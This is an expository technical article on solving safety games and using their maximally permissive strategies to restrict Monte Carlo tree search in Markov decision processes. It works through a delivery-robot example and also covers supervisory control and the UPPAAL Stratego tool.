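# Safety games as a source of safe-action advice for online planning in stochastic systems

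## Choosing actions one at a time in a system with chance

A safety game is a two-player game on a graph in which one player, the controller, tries to keep a system out of bad states and the other, the environment, tries to drive it into one. Such games come from formal verification, the part of computer science that checks systems against precise specifications. Solving a safety game gives the winning region, which is the set of states from which the controller can avoid bad states forever, and the actions that keep the system in that region. In planning under uncertainty, a controller collects reward in a system where chance partly decides what happens next. If the system is large, the controller usually has to rely on random sampling. A sampling planner can use the solution of a safety game as advice, a formal restriction on the futures it considers, so that it samples only safe actions.

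Verification algorithms give strong guarantees but tend to cope only with models of moderate size, while methods from artificial intelligence and machine learning usually scale further but guarantee less (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin, 2020, *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs*). This trade-off is the reason for combining the two approaches.

### Markov decision processes

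The usual model for a controller facing chance is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has finite sets of states and actions. For every state s and action a, it specifies a probability distribution P(s, a) over next states and a reward R(s, a), which may be negative. Many versions add a terminal reward T(s) for being in state s when the steps run out. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

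A path is a sequence of states and actions in which each state after the first has a nonzero probability given the state and action before it. A strategy, often called a "policy" in the literature, determines what the controller does after each path so far. Once the strategy is fixed, every path has a definite probability. The total reward of a path over a horizon of n steps is the sum of its n rewards plus the terminal reward of its last state. The expected total reward of a strategy is the average of this total over all paths, weighted by their probabilities, and an optimal strategy for horizon n maximizes this average.

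A safety requirement specifies a set of bad states, and a strategy meets it if no path that can occur under the strategy contains one of them. A weaker form covers only the next H steps. In both forms, no amount of reward can make up for violating the requirement.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot makes deliveries from a base by one of two routes, and cannot get up again if it falls. Chakraborty's doctoral thesis, *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Advice*, uses a similar but milder model, in which a running robot sometimes falls but can stand up again.

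| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Short cut | 5 | Corridor (0.9) or ramp (0.1) |
| Base | Long way | 2 | Base |
| Corridor | Only move | 0 | Base |
| Ramp | Only move | 0 | Edge |
| Edge | Only move | 0, with a penalty of D on a fall | Fallen (0.5) or base (0.5) |
| Fallen | None | 0 | Fallen, for ever |

"Fallen" is the only bad state. The short cut through the corridor earns the robot 5 in two steps, or 2.5 per step, compared with 2 per step for the long way. But each use of the short cut ends in a fall with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A robot that always takes it completes twenty trips without falling with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

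For a model this small, a method called value iteration finds the optimal strategy exactly. Let V₀(s) be the terminal reward, here 0 everywhere, and compute the best expected total reward for one more step at a time:

Vᵢ₊₁(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s, a)(s′) · Vᵢ(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. At the edge, R is the average reward, −D/2. With a horizon of one step, the short cut has the higher value at the base, 5 against 2. With two steps, the long way has the higher value, 7 against 5, because the robot can take the long way first and the short cut second. The ramp does not affect this result, because a fall takes three steps from the base and so cannot happen within a two-step plan.

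At three steps, the calculation includes the danger. The short cut is worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × D/2 = 9.5 − D/20 and the long way is worth 9, so the short cut remains optimal as long as D is below 10. If D is 100, the short cut is worth only 4.5 and the long way is better. A penalty lets the planner weigh a fall against earnings, which the safety requirement does not allow.

### Planning only the next action

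Value iteration has to visit every state in every round, and the number of states grows very quickly as a system gains parts. Bellman, who introduced MDPs in 1957, called this the curse of dimensionality. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues work with the arcade game Pac-Man, where a small 9-by-21 grid has about 10¹⁶ reachable states and the classical grid about 10²³. Memory is a problem as well as computing time. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) note in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* that for N states, just reading the table of probabilities can take time proportional to N², and writing down a general strategy takes space of the order of N.

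Online planning avoids both problems by never producing the full strategy. The planner receives the current state and returns a single action. The controller executes that action, chance determines the next state, and the planner starts again from there. In receding-horizon control, a common form of online planning, the planner fixes a horizon H, looks for an optimal or near-optimal plan over the next H steps, and keeps only its first action. With a horizon of five, the robot plans five steps, takes one, and then plans another five from the state it reaches.

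The choice of H matters. A planner with a horizon of one would send the robot down the short cut on every visit to the base. For large H, Chakraborty uses a result from the standard theory of MDPs. If every action in every state has some chance of leaving the state unchanged, then with a large enough H the receding-horizon strategy comes as close as desired to the best possible long-run average reward. Adding a small chance of staying put gives any MDP this property and changes neither the optimal average nor the memoryless strategies that reach it.

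Looking ahead can take a lot of computation, however, because the possible futures form a tree rooted at the current state, and this tree may grow exponentially with H. Kearns and colleagues showed that a planner can do without most of the tree. Their algorithm needs only a generative model, a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state and a reward. It draws C next states for each of the k actions, then repeats this from each drawn state down to depth H. The time per decision does not depend on the number of states, but it grows as (kC) to the power H. With two actions, ten draws for each and a horizon of eight, there are about 26 billion branches.

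### Monte Carlo tree search

Uniform sampling of this sort spends as much effort on hopeless actions as on promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, builds its tree unevenly, going deeper where the results so far look good. The tree alternates between decision nodes, where the planner picks an action, and chance nodes, where the simulator draws the next state, as *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) describes it. Each node stores how many iterations have passed through it and the average reward they collected from there on. One iteration has four stages:

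1. Selection: starting from the current state, the search goes down the existing tree, choosing an action at each decision node and drawing a next state after it.
2. Expansion: when the draw produces a node that the tree does not yet contain, the search adds it.
3. Simulation: from the new node the search plays on to the horizon, usually with actions picked uniformly at random, and takes the total reward as a first estimate of the node's value.
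4. Update: the search passes the result back up the path and corrects the counts and averages on the way.

The last stage averages the results. If an action has an average Q and the new result is G, the average becomes Q + (G − Q)/N, where N is the number of visits, including the new one. Wu (2026), in *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?*, argues that the four named stages of MCTS amount to a familiar reinforcement learning method that samples whole trajectories and averages their returns. On this account, much of the usefulness of MCTS in very large systems comes from concentrating simulations on states that matter for the current decision.

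Selection needs a rule, and the best-known one is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed it in 2006. They treated every decision node as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, one machine per action. A gambler in front of such a row wants to play the machine that has paid best so far but also has to try the others now and then, in case an early run of bad luck hid a good one. At node p, UCT picks the action a with the largest value of

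value(p, a) + C · √( ln count(p) / count(p, a) )

Here value(p, a) is the average reward that the search has collected from p onwards after choosing a, count(p) is the number of iterations that have passed through p, and count(p, a) is the number of those in which the search chose a. The symbol ln is the natural logarithm. C is a positive constant that sets the weight of exploration, and is unrelated to the number of draws in the previous method. The second term gives a larger bonus to actions that the search has tried less often. It shrinks each time the search tries a and grows slowly while the search tries other actions. The search tries actions with a count of zero first.

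Suppose the robot stands at the base with H = 3 and D = 100, and the planner has run ten iterations. It tried the short cut in six of them, all of which went through the corridor, with an average of 8.5. It tried the long way in the other four, with an average of 7.25. With C = 2, the rule gives scores of about 9.7 for the short cut and 8.8 for the long way, so the planner tries the short cut again in the eleventh iteration. With C = 10, the scores would be about 14.7 and 14.8, and the planner would try the long way. C therefore has to suit the scale of the rewards.

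With C still set to 2, when the simulator first draws the ramp, the search adds a node for it and continues the simulation from there. If the robot then moves to the edge and falls, the iteration earns 5 − 100 = −95, and the average for the short cut drops from 8.5 to about −6.3. If the robot instead gets back from the edge to the base, the iteration earns 5 and the average drops only to 8. When time runs out, the planner returns the action with the higher average at the root, so a single random outcome at the edge can determine which action it returns in this search.

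MCTS is popular because it needs only a simulator, with no explicit table of probabilities, and can stop at any time and still return an answer, two advantages mentioned in the course slides *Bayes-adaptive MDPs*. Kocsis and Szepesvári stated that, as the number of iterations n grows, the error in the expected value at the root shrinks in proportion to (ln n)/n and the probability of choosing a wrong action goes to zero. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found the proof incomplete because it assumes an independence that fails inside a tree, where the rewards at one node depend on choices that the search is still revising further down. They proved convergence for a bonus that grows with the fourth root of the node's count, instead of the square root of a logarithm used in UCT. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026),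 their result covers MDPs with deterministic transitions, and later work extended it to stochastic ones.

### What a sample can miss

These guarantees concern the long run, but a planner that has to act now stops after a finite number of simulations. In ten simulations of the short cut, the probability of never encountering the ramp is 0.9^10, about 35%, and the probability of never encountering the fall is 0.95^10, about 60%. If the ramp never comes up, the short cut appears to be worth as much as 10 over three steps, while the long way can reach at most 9, so a planner that relies on its averages may well choose the short cut. Raising D does not help in that case, because a penalty that no simulation incurred does not affect the averages.

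The risk also accumulates because online planning starts over at every step. If the robot plans ten separate times at the base and simulates the short cut ten times in each search, the chance that at least one of those searches misses the ramp is almost 99%.

More simulations help, but the number needed grows as the danger gets rarer. Bringing the chance of missing the ramp below 1% takes 44 simulations of the short cut. For an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, it takes about 4,600, and for one in a million, about 4.6 million. These counts cover only one action in one state. A disaster several decisions away is harder still to find, because the search must first choose the actions that lead to where it can happen. Misleading early results can also keep a search away from an important outcome for a very long time. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024)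 constructs a chain of 25 decisions with the best reward at its end, and proves that one variant of UCT needs at least 2¹⁰²⁴ steps to reach it. Breadth-first search of a full binary tree of that depth takes 2²⁵ steps, about 34 million. The example is a deliberate worst case and concerns a hidden reward, but a search guided by averages can overlook a hidden disaster for the same reason.

Ruling out actions can also make the search faster. Kocsis and Szepesvári observe that if a search could drop half of the actions at every stage, the work for a lookahead of depth d would shrink by a factor of 2^d, which is 1,024 at depth ten. UCT has to discover by trial which actions to drop, and each trial of a dangerous action uses part of the search budget.

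Solving a safety game, either beforehand or during planning, identifies the actions after which the environment could force a visit to a bad state. The search leaves those actions out and uses its simulations to find the most rewarding of the rest.

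## How a safety game is solved

### The game

A safety game is played on a finite graph. The controller owns some positions and the environment owns the rest, and every position has at least one outgoing edge. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, 2023) describes a play as the movement of a token. The owner of the token's current position chooses an outgoing edge and moves the token along it. This continues forever, so a play is an infinite path. The controller wins if the token never enters a bad position; otherwise the environment wins.

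The delivery robot fits this form. In each state the controller picks an action, which moves the token to the environment position for that state and action. The environment then picks one of the possible next states. These two moves make up one step. After the short cut, for example, the environment chooses between the corridor and the ramp, whereas in the original model this outcome is random. The robot's game has five controller positions (one per state), six environment positions (one per action, if lying still after a fall counts as an action) and 14 edges. Post(s, a) denotes the set of states that can follow state s after action a.

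A strategy in such a game gives the controller a nonempty set of allowed actions to choose from after every history (the path so far). It is memoryless if this set depends only on the current state. A strategy wins from a state s if no play that starts in s and follows the strategy ever enters a bad state, whatever the environment does, even if it knows the strategy in advance.

### Deleting states

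The winning region can be found by starting with all states that are not bad and throwing out, round after round, those in which the controller has no good action left. Let S be the set of all states and B the set of bad ones. Then

W₀ = S \ B

Wᵢ₊₁ = { s in Wᵢ : some action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ }

Here S \ B is the set of states in S that are not in B, and ⊆ means "lies inside". A state stays in the set after a round if at least one of its actions keeps every possible next state in the current set. The condition covers every possible next state because the environment could choose any of them. The procedure stops at the first round that deletes nothing. It always reaches such a round because the number of states is finite and every earlier round deletes at least one. The remaining states form the winning region W.

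For the robot, the procedure starts with the four states other than "fallen".

| Round | States at the start | State deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base, corridor, ramp, edge | Edge | Its only move can end in a fall |
| 2 | Base, corridor, ramp | Ramp | Its only move leads to the edge |
| 3 | Base, corridor | None | Both states have a move that leads to the base |

The ramp stays in the set after the first round because the edge is still in the set during that round. The second round removes the ramp because the robot cannot avoid the edge after reaching it, even though it cannot fall while on the ramp. In the third round, the short cut is no longer safe because it can end on the ramp. The base stays in the set because the long way leads back to it, and a state needs only one safe action to stay in the set.

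The winning region is therefore {base, corridor}, and the only allowed action at the base is the long way. A robot that starts at the base and takes only allowed actions never enters the corridor. The corridor still belongs to the winning region because a robot that starts there can return to the base and stay safe from then on.

In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) describe a version that deletes one position at a time. The order of deletion does not affect the result, because the set of remaining positions only shrinks, so a position without a good action will not have one later.

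### Growing the attractor

The same problem can be solved backwards from the bad states, by collecting the states from which the environment can force a visit to one of them:

A₀ = B

Aᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ ∪ { s : for every action a, Post(s, a) contains a state of Aᵢ }

The attractor is the set at which this sequence stops growing. For the robot, A₀ is {fallen}. The first round adds the edge, the second adds the ramp and the third adds nothing.

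A state's rank is the round in which it enters the set, so the edge has rank 1 and the ramp has rank 2. In a state of rank i, every action has an outcome of lower rank. If the environment chooses such an outcome each time, the token reaches a bad state within i steps.

The two methods produce complementary sets in every round. W₀ contains exactly the states outside A₀. Suppose that Wᵢ contains exactly the states outside Aᵢ. The next deletion round keeps a state of Wᵢ if one of its actions has all its outcomes in Wᵢ, or equivalently, no outcome in Aᵢ. This is also the condition for the state to stay out of Aᵢ₊₁. So Wᵢ₊₁ contains exactly the states outside Aᵢ₊₁, and both methods stop in the same round.

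The controller wins from every state in W. Because the last round deleted nothing, every state in W has an action whose outcomes all lie in W. A controller that always takes such an action never leaves W, which contains no bad state. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) uses the term "closed set" for a set like this, where one player can always stay and the other has no edge out.

Every state therefore has a winner: the controller wins from W and the environment wins from the attractor. Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann (2018), in *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis*, prove this by a similar argument and add that each player can win from its own states with a memoryless strategy. Some games have no such guaranteed winner. In rock-paper-scissors, an example from Fijalkow and colleagues, the players move at the same time and neither has a strategy that beats every choice of the other.

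### How much work it takes

A simple program for the deletion method checks all remaining states in each round, which can be wasteful. For example, 1,000 states might form a chain in which each state's only action leads to the next, and the last state's action leads to a bad state. Each round then deletes only the last remaining state, so the program needs about 500,000 checks to delete the whole chain.

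A better program keeps a count, for each state, of the actions still usable there, and a list of deleted states it has not yet processed. At first the list holds the bad states. The program takes a state t off the list and goes through every state s and action a for which taking a in s can lead to t. If a is still usable in s, the program crosses it out and lowers the count of s by one. If the count drops to zero and s is not yet deleted, the program deletes s and adds it to the list.

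In the robot's game, processing "fallen" crosses out the only move at the edge, so the edge goes on the list. Processing the edge then puts the ramp on the list. Processing the ramp crosses out the short cut, which lowers the base's count of usable moves from two to one, so the base is not added and the list is empty. The only usable moves left are the long way and the move out of the corridor, and these are the safe actions. The program therefore finds the winning region and the allowed actions in a single pass.

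Each state comes off the list at most once, so the program follows each edge backwards at most once. The work is therefore proportional to the number of edges, or about 1,000 operations for the chain. Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm with such counters for reachability games, in which a player tries to reach a target. A safety game is a reachability game for the environment, which tries to reach the bad states. The algorithm's linear bound assumes that changing a counter takes constant time, and on a Turing machine the work grows by a logarithmic factor. In the *Introduction* to the published edition of the book, Fijalkow (2026) calls the linear-time algorithm the book's most fundamental result.

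Solving the game takes time linear in the size of the graph, but the graph may be enormous. *Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) deals with scheduling problems of more than 10²⁰ states, and no computer can go through a graph that large edge by edge.

### The most general strategy

The most general strategy allows, in every state s of the winning region W, every action a with Post(s, a) ⊆ W. Chakraborty uses this name, and others call it the maximally permissive or most permissive strategy. This strategy allows the robot only one action at the base and one in the corridor. If the base had a third action, a trip to a charger from which the only move leads back to the base, the charger would join the winning region. The strategy would then allow both the long way and the trip to the charger.

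Bernet and colleagues prove that the most general strategy contains every other winning strategy. They compare strategies by the plays that can occur when the controller follows the strategy from a state in which it wins. One strategy contains another if it permits all the plays that the other permits. The comparison does not depend on what a strategy prescribes after histories that cannot occur under it.

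The most general strategy wins because the token never leaves W. If a strategy allows, at some point in one of its plays, an action that can lead to a state t outside W, the environment can choose t. Since t lies in the attractor, the environment can then force a visit to a bad state, so the strategy does not win. A winning strategy can therefore use only actions whose outcomes all lie in W, and the most general strategy allows all of these actions.

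This argument also holds when the other strategy uses memory. The most general strategy is itself memoryless, but it contains every winning strategy, including those that use memory, such as one that visits the charger after every fifth delivery. It is unique because two strategies that contain each other permit the same plays.

A planner can combine allowed actions freely, because each one leads to a state in W whatever the environment does, and every state in W has at least one allowed action. The robot may take the long way now and go to the charger next, toss a coin each time, or switch plans halfway through. The planner only has to check that its next action is allowed, regardless of how it reached the current state. This keeps infinite plays safe too, because any breach of safety would have to occur after a finite number of steps.

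Shields, which block or replace an agent's unsafe actions, can use the same property. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) connects shields with safety games and maximally permissive winning strategies.

### Supervisors in control theory

The idea comes from both logic and control engineering. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of constructing a system automatically from its specification. According to Fijalkow and colleagues, Robert McNaughton first treated this problem as a game between the system and its environment, in a 1965 technical report. Lawrence Landweber found an error in McNaughton's solution, and Büchi and Landweber published the first correct one in 1969.

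Control engineers started from an existing system, called the plant, and asked how to restrict it. Bloem and colleagues credit Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham with the first study of this problem, which at first concerned only safety. The plants are discrete event systems, whose state changes abruptly when an event occurs. Ramadge and Wonham give computer operating systems as an example in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*. A supervisor watches the events and can disable some but not others, and it cannot force any event to happen.

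The theory describes a plant's behavior as a language, a set of event sequences. A language is controllable if no event that the supervisor cannot prevent can extend a sequence in the language to one outside it. Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists to a search for the largest controllable language within the legal one. Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, showed how to find it by starting with the legal language and applying the same operator repeatedly until the language stops changing. If finite automata can recognize the languages involved, a finite number of rounds is enough.

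Suppose the supervisor can disable only the robot's two departures from the base, by the short cut and by the long way. The legal sequences are those without a fall. They do not form a controllable language, because a robot at the edge may fall and the supervisor cannot prevent it. The deletion method, applied to sequences of events instead of states, therefore removes the sequences that reach the edge, then those that reach the ramp, and finally those that use the short cut.

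If the supervisor could also disable the move off the ramp, the robot would stop there, and the ramp would be safe. In a safety game, however, a player always has to move, so it can stand still only if the graph includes an action for it.

Control theory has a similar concept for systems with continuous states, such as positions and speeds. A set is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some control input keeps the next state in the set. When disturbances act on the system, that input must keep the next state in the set whatever the disturbance. The winning region of a safety game is the largest controlled invariant set that contains no bad state. In a continuous space the deletion method may never finish, because each round can remove a smaller region than the last.

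Bernet and colleagues give two practical reasons for wanting a supervisor that forbids as little as possible. If a temporary fault makes one action unavailable, a permissive controller may be able to take another instead of waiting. Engineers may also want to refine the controller later, which is possible only if the first version still allows the behavior they need. A planner that looks for high rewards among the safe actions refines the controller in this way.

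### Why goals are harder

A most general strategy need not exist when the controller has to reach a goal. Ignoring the short cut, suppose the robot must visit the charger at least once. Taking the long way first does no harm, because it brings the robot back to the base, from which it can always go to the charger. But if the robot takes the long way every time, it never reaches the charger, even though it could still have done so after every move.

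No winning strategy can contain all the others in this game. For every number k, the robot wins by making k deliveries and then going to the charger. A strategy that contains all of these must allow another delivery after any number of deliveries, so it also allows the robot to deliver forever and never go to the charger.

Bernet and colleagues generalize this argument to parity games, where every position carries a number and the controller wins if the smallest number that comes up infinitely often is even. Safety and reachability games can both be written as parity games. If a parity game has a largest winning strategy, that strategy is to stay in the winning region, and a safety game on the same graph has the same largest strategy. Bernet and colleagues see this as one reason why work on controller synthesis has concentrated on safety. *A Turn-Based Approach for Qualitative Time Concurrent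 Games* studies permissive strategies for safety and reachability games, and accordingly offers a linear-time method for finding a most permissive strategy "when it exists".

A controller can still have a useful set of allowed actions for reaching a goal. One option is to allow only actions that reduce the number of steps within which it can guarantee arrival. The robot is then certain to reach the charger, but it has to go there at once and cannot make a delivery first.

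A deadline leaves more freedom. If the robot must visit the charger within ten steps, failure happens at a definite moment, so the goal becomes a safety requirement. The state must then include the number of steps taken and whether the robot has visited the charger, and ten steps without a visit count as bad. The most general strategy in this larger game allows up to nine deliveries before the trip. Bernet and colleagues use counters similarly for parity games, counting visits to odd-numbered positions and treating an overflow as a bad state. Their strategy permits everything that any memoryless winning strategy permits, but the safety game used to compute it can be exponentially larger than the original game.

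### Safety for a limited number of steps

For the weaker safety requirement, Chakraborty defines a finite-horizon safety game, which the controller wins if no bad state occurs up to step h. The deletion method also solves this game, because W_h, the set that remains after h rounds, contains exactly the states from which the controller can stay safe for h steps. W₀ contains every state that is not bad. A state is safe for h + 1 steps if it is not bad and has an action after which every possible next state is safe for h steps.

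For the robot without the charger, the sets are

W₀ = {base, corridor, ramp, edge}

W₁ = {base, corridor, ramp}

W₂ = W₃ = … = {base, corridor}

With h steps to go, the controller may take an action if all its outcomes lie in W_{h−1}. At the base, the short cut is allowed with one or two steps to go, because the ramp is in both W₀ and W₁, but not with three, because the ramp is not in W₂. The most general strategy for a fixed horizon therefore depends on the number of steps left as well as on the state. A robot with three steps to go has to take the long way first, but after that it may take the short cut, because time will run out before it can fall.

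Every W_h contains the whole winning region, so a check with a short horizon never forbids an action that is safe forever, but it can allow actions that are not. In the chain of 1,000 states, a state 101 steps from the end passes a check with a horizon of 100, although the controller cannot avoid failure from there. The sets shrink as h grows. Once two successive sets are equal, they and all later sets equal W. This happens at h = 2 for the robot, but only at h = 1,000 for the chain.

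This matters in online planning, where the controller repeats the check with the same horizon at every step. With a horizon of two, the robot may take the short cut and end up on the ramp. The only move from there leads to the edge, which is not in W₁, so no action passes the next check, and the robot can no longer be kept safe if the environment plays against it. With a horizon of three, the check tests whether outcomes are in W₂, which is the winning region. The robot then always takes the long way and always has an allowed action.

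## Reading a stochastic system as a game

### From chance to an opponent

The safety game built from an MDP keeps the MDP's states, actions and bad states, but replaces each distribution P(s, a) with its support Post(s, a), the set of next states with nonzero probability. An opponent replaces chance and may choose any state in this set, however unlikely it was in the MDP. The game has no probabilities or rewards.

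The robot's game is built from its MDP in this way. As Chakraborty notes, every path of the MDP matches exactly one path of the game, so a strategy for one is also a strategy for the other.

Many MDPs lead to the same game. A robot whose short cut ends on the ramp once in a million trips gives the same game as one whose short cut ends there once in ten. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) uses a game against "Nature" to study families of MDPs with the same support. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "unknown MDP" for a model without its probabilities.

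Replacing chance with an opponent is pessimistic, because random outcomes are not selected to be the worst possible. Whether anything is lost depends on what the controller has to achieve.

### Why nothing is lost for safety

If the requirement is zero risk, the game gives exactly the right answer: a strategy has probability zero of ever visiting a bad state if and only if it wins the safety game. The proof uses the probability of a finite path, which Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi (2013), in *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes*, write as a product:

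Pr(s₀a₀s₁…sₙ) = ∏ σ(aᵢ | s₀…sᵢ) · P(sᵢ, aᵢ)(sᵢ₊₁), for i from 0 to n − 1

Here σ(aᵢ | s₀…sᵢ) is the probability that the strategy picks action aᵢ after the path so far. If the strategy is deterministic, this probability is 1 for the chosen action. The starting state s₀ is fixed.

If a strategy does not win the game, the opponent can make choices that lead to a bad state after finitely many steps. The strategy can choose every action on that path, and every next state lies in the support, so each of these choices and transitions has positive probability. The probability of the path is the product of these finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive too. The strategy therefore has a positive risk of reaching a bad state, like the 0.05 risk of a fall on each short cut.

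Now suppose the strategy wins. The risk is the sum of the probabilities of all finite paths that end in their first bad state. No such path can occur under the strategy, so the sum is zero. The same proof works for safety over the next h steps.

A controller outside the winning region cannot push its risk arbitrarily close to zero, because the ranks of the attractor give a positive lower bound. Let p be the smallest positive probability in the MDP. In a state of rank i, every action has an outcome of lower rank, which occurs with probability at least p. Whatever the controller does, it therefore reaches a bad state within i steps with probability at least pⁱ. The ramp has rank 2 and p is 0.1, so the lower bound there is 0.01, while the true risk is 0.5.

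The literature distinguishes three degrees of success. A strategy wins surely if every possible path is good, and almost surely if the good paths have probability 1. A controller wins limit-surely if it has strategies that succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Doyen and colleagues note that all three coincide for safety. Random and adversarial environments also give the same attractor. *Average Case Analysis of the Classical Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines the "random attractor" of an MDP by the same rules as an opponent's attractor.

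All this depends on the user demanding zero risk. If the user accepts a small risk, the probabilities matter again, and the game does not include them.

### Why the game is too pessimistic about goals

In the robot model that Chakraborty uses, a fallen robot can try to stand up any number of times, and each try succeeds with probability 0.5. The probability of ten failures in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and the probability of failing forever is zero. On average, the robot gets up after two tries.

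In the game, the opponent can make every try fail, so the robot stays down forever and the controller loses. In the stochastic system, the same task succeeds with probability 1.

The proof for safety doesn't work here because the robot could still stand up after any finite number of failed tries. It fails for good only on the infinite path of failures, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × …, or zero. A deadline turns the goal into a safety requirement and so restores the match between game and MDP. If the robot must stand up within ten tries, no strategy has zero risk and none wins the game.

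Even without a deadline, the states from which the controller can reach a goal with probability 1 depend only on the supports, according to *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014). Finding them requires a different calculation, which looks for the largest set of states with two properties: the controller can stay in the set until it reaches the goal, using only actions whose outcomes all lie in the set, and from every state in the set some path of such actions leads to the goal. Staying in the set is a safety game. The path to the goal only has to exist, because a controller that can keep trying will eventually complete it with probability 1. The fallen robot passes this test because each try leaves it either lying or standing.

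### The safe part of the MDP

The game shows which actions are safe, but not which of them pay best. For that, the planner needs the probabilities back. The safe part of an MDP has the following components:

- its states are those of the winning region W;
- its actions in a state s are those with Post(s, a) ⊆ W;
- its probabilities and rewards are those of the original MDP.

The result is again an MDP, because allowed actions never lead out of W and the probabilities of each action's outcomes therefore still add up to 1 without rescaling. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues call a similar construction the "safe region" and also remove every state the system cannot reach from its initial state. If the robot starts at the base, only the base and the long way remain.

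The most general strategy contains every winning strategy, so the safe part includes every zero-risk strategy. The highest expected reward in the safe part is therefore the highest that any zero-risk strategy can achieve. Solving the game first and optimizing afterwards loses no reward beyond what the safety requirement itself rules out.

A small scheduling problem from Busatto-Gaston and colleagues shows what the probabilities add. Every three ticks, a processor receives one hard job and one soft job, both due two ticks later. The hard job takes one tick and must never be late. The soft job takes one tick with probability 0.4 and two ticks with probability 0.6, and finishing it late incurs a penalty of 10. The game forbids only choices that leave no tick for the hard job before its deadline.

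One safe schedule never runs the soft job and incurs a penalty of 10 every three ticks, about 3.33 per tick. A better one gives the spare tick to the soft job. It misses the soft deadline with probability 0.6, so its average penalty is 2 per tick, the lowest possible.

If the planner instead minimized cost against the opponent, it would rank these schedules equally. The opponent would make every soft job take two ticks, so both schedules would have a cost of 10 every time. Changing the probabilities would change the expected cost but not the game or the allowed actions. If only one soft job in a hundred took two ticks, the better schedule would have a cost of about 0.03 per tick.

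### UPPAAL Stratego

UPPAAL Stratego treated one model as both a game and a stochastic system several years before the work on advice for MCTS. David, Jensen and colleagues presented it in *Uppaal Stratego* in 2015 as a branch of UPPAAL, a tool for verifying systems in which timing matters. Its models have clocks and a quantity, such as waiting time, that accumulates during a run. The controller chooses some of the moves, and the environment determines the others at random.

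Larsen (2019), in *Synthesis of Safe, Optimal and Compact Strategies for Stochastic Hybrid Games*, sets out the procedure:

1. Stratego ignores the probabilities and prices, which leaves a timed game against an opponent.
2. A second tool, UPPAAL Tiga, solves this game and produces the most permissive safe strategy.
3. Stratego applies the strategy to the original model, so that only safe choices remain and the probabilities and prices return.
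4. Reinforcement learning on simulated runs then looks for a strategy with a low expected cost among those choices.

The learning in the last step may not reach the optimum, but it cannot make the result unsafe, because it chooses only from actions that the safe strategy allows.

David and colleagues illustrate the tool with several people who share a newspaper. Only one person can read a given section at a time, everyone has a preferred order, and chance determines how long each section takes. One reader, Kim, has to catch a plane within an hour, and the tool computes a strategy that guarantees this for all possible reading times. A second reader, Marius, cannot join Kim under this strategy, so the tool then optimizes for a third, Peter, to join instead. UPPAAL's published examples also include a cruise control for cars, which the tool first makes safe and then optimizes for progress on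 the road.

Stratego originally computed a whole strategy in advance, which can be hard to store. Larsen mentions strategies that take up gigabytes even for systems of moderate size. *SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) replaces the long lists with decision trees, which are two orders of magnitude smaller for the cruise control. Each leaf covers many states and proposes only actions allowed in all of them, so the compression does not weaken the safety guarantee. A neural network would also be compact, but Larsen warns that it may easily destroy the guarantee.

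Later applications to floor heating and traffic lights compute the strategy during operation and don't have to store it. Larsen adds that this can be too slow for controllers that must react within milliseconds.

### When the model is wrong

The game uses only the supports, so an error in the model's probabilities affects the game only if it changes a support. The table shows three errors in the model of the delivery robot. In the true system, the long way is the only action allowed at the base.

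| Error in the model | Example | Actions allowed at the base | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong probability | Short cut ends on the ramp with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1 | Long way | None on safety |
| Missing outcome | Short cut always ends in the corridor | Short cut and long way | Each short cut ends in a fall with probability 0.05 |
| Extra outcome | Long way can end on the ramp | None | The model offers no safe action |

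A wrong probability can reduce reward, because the planner optimizes with it. Chakraborty and Busatto-Gaston and colleagues adapt a known bound for this loss. Take an MDP with n states, a smallest positive probability p and rewards between 0 and 1. If a model has the same supports and every probability in it is within β · p/(8n) of the true value, a memoryless strategy that is optimal in the model loses at most β in long-run average reward. With 1,000 states, p = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the largest allowed error is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. Computing the safe region doesn't require this accuracy. In their scheduling work, where the task distributions are unknown at first, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues can compute it before they learn any probabilities.

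An outcome missing from the model is dangerous because the planner cannot detect the omission in its own simulations. The simulator draws from the same model and never produces that outcome, so neither the advice nor the search accounts for it.

Adding an imaginary outcome to an action makes the controller too cautious, and the effect can spread well beyond that action. In the last row of the table, one such outcome empties the winning region. The deletion method removes the edge and the ramp as before, then the base, where both actions now seem to risk the ramp, and finally the corridor, whose only move leads to the base.

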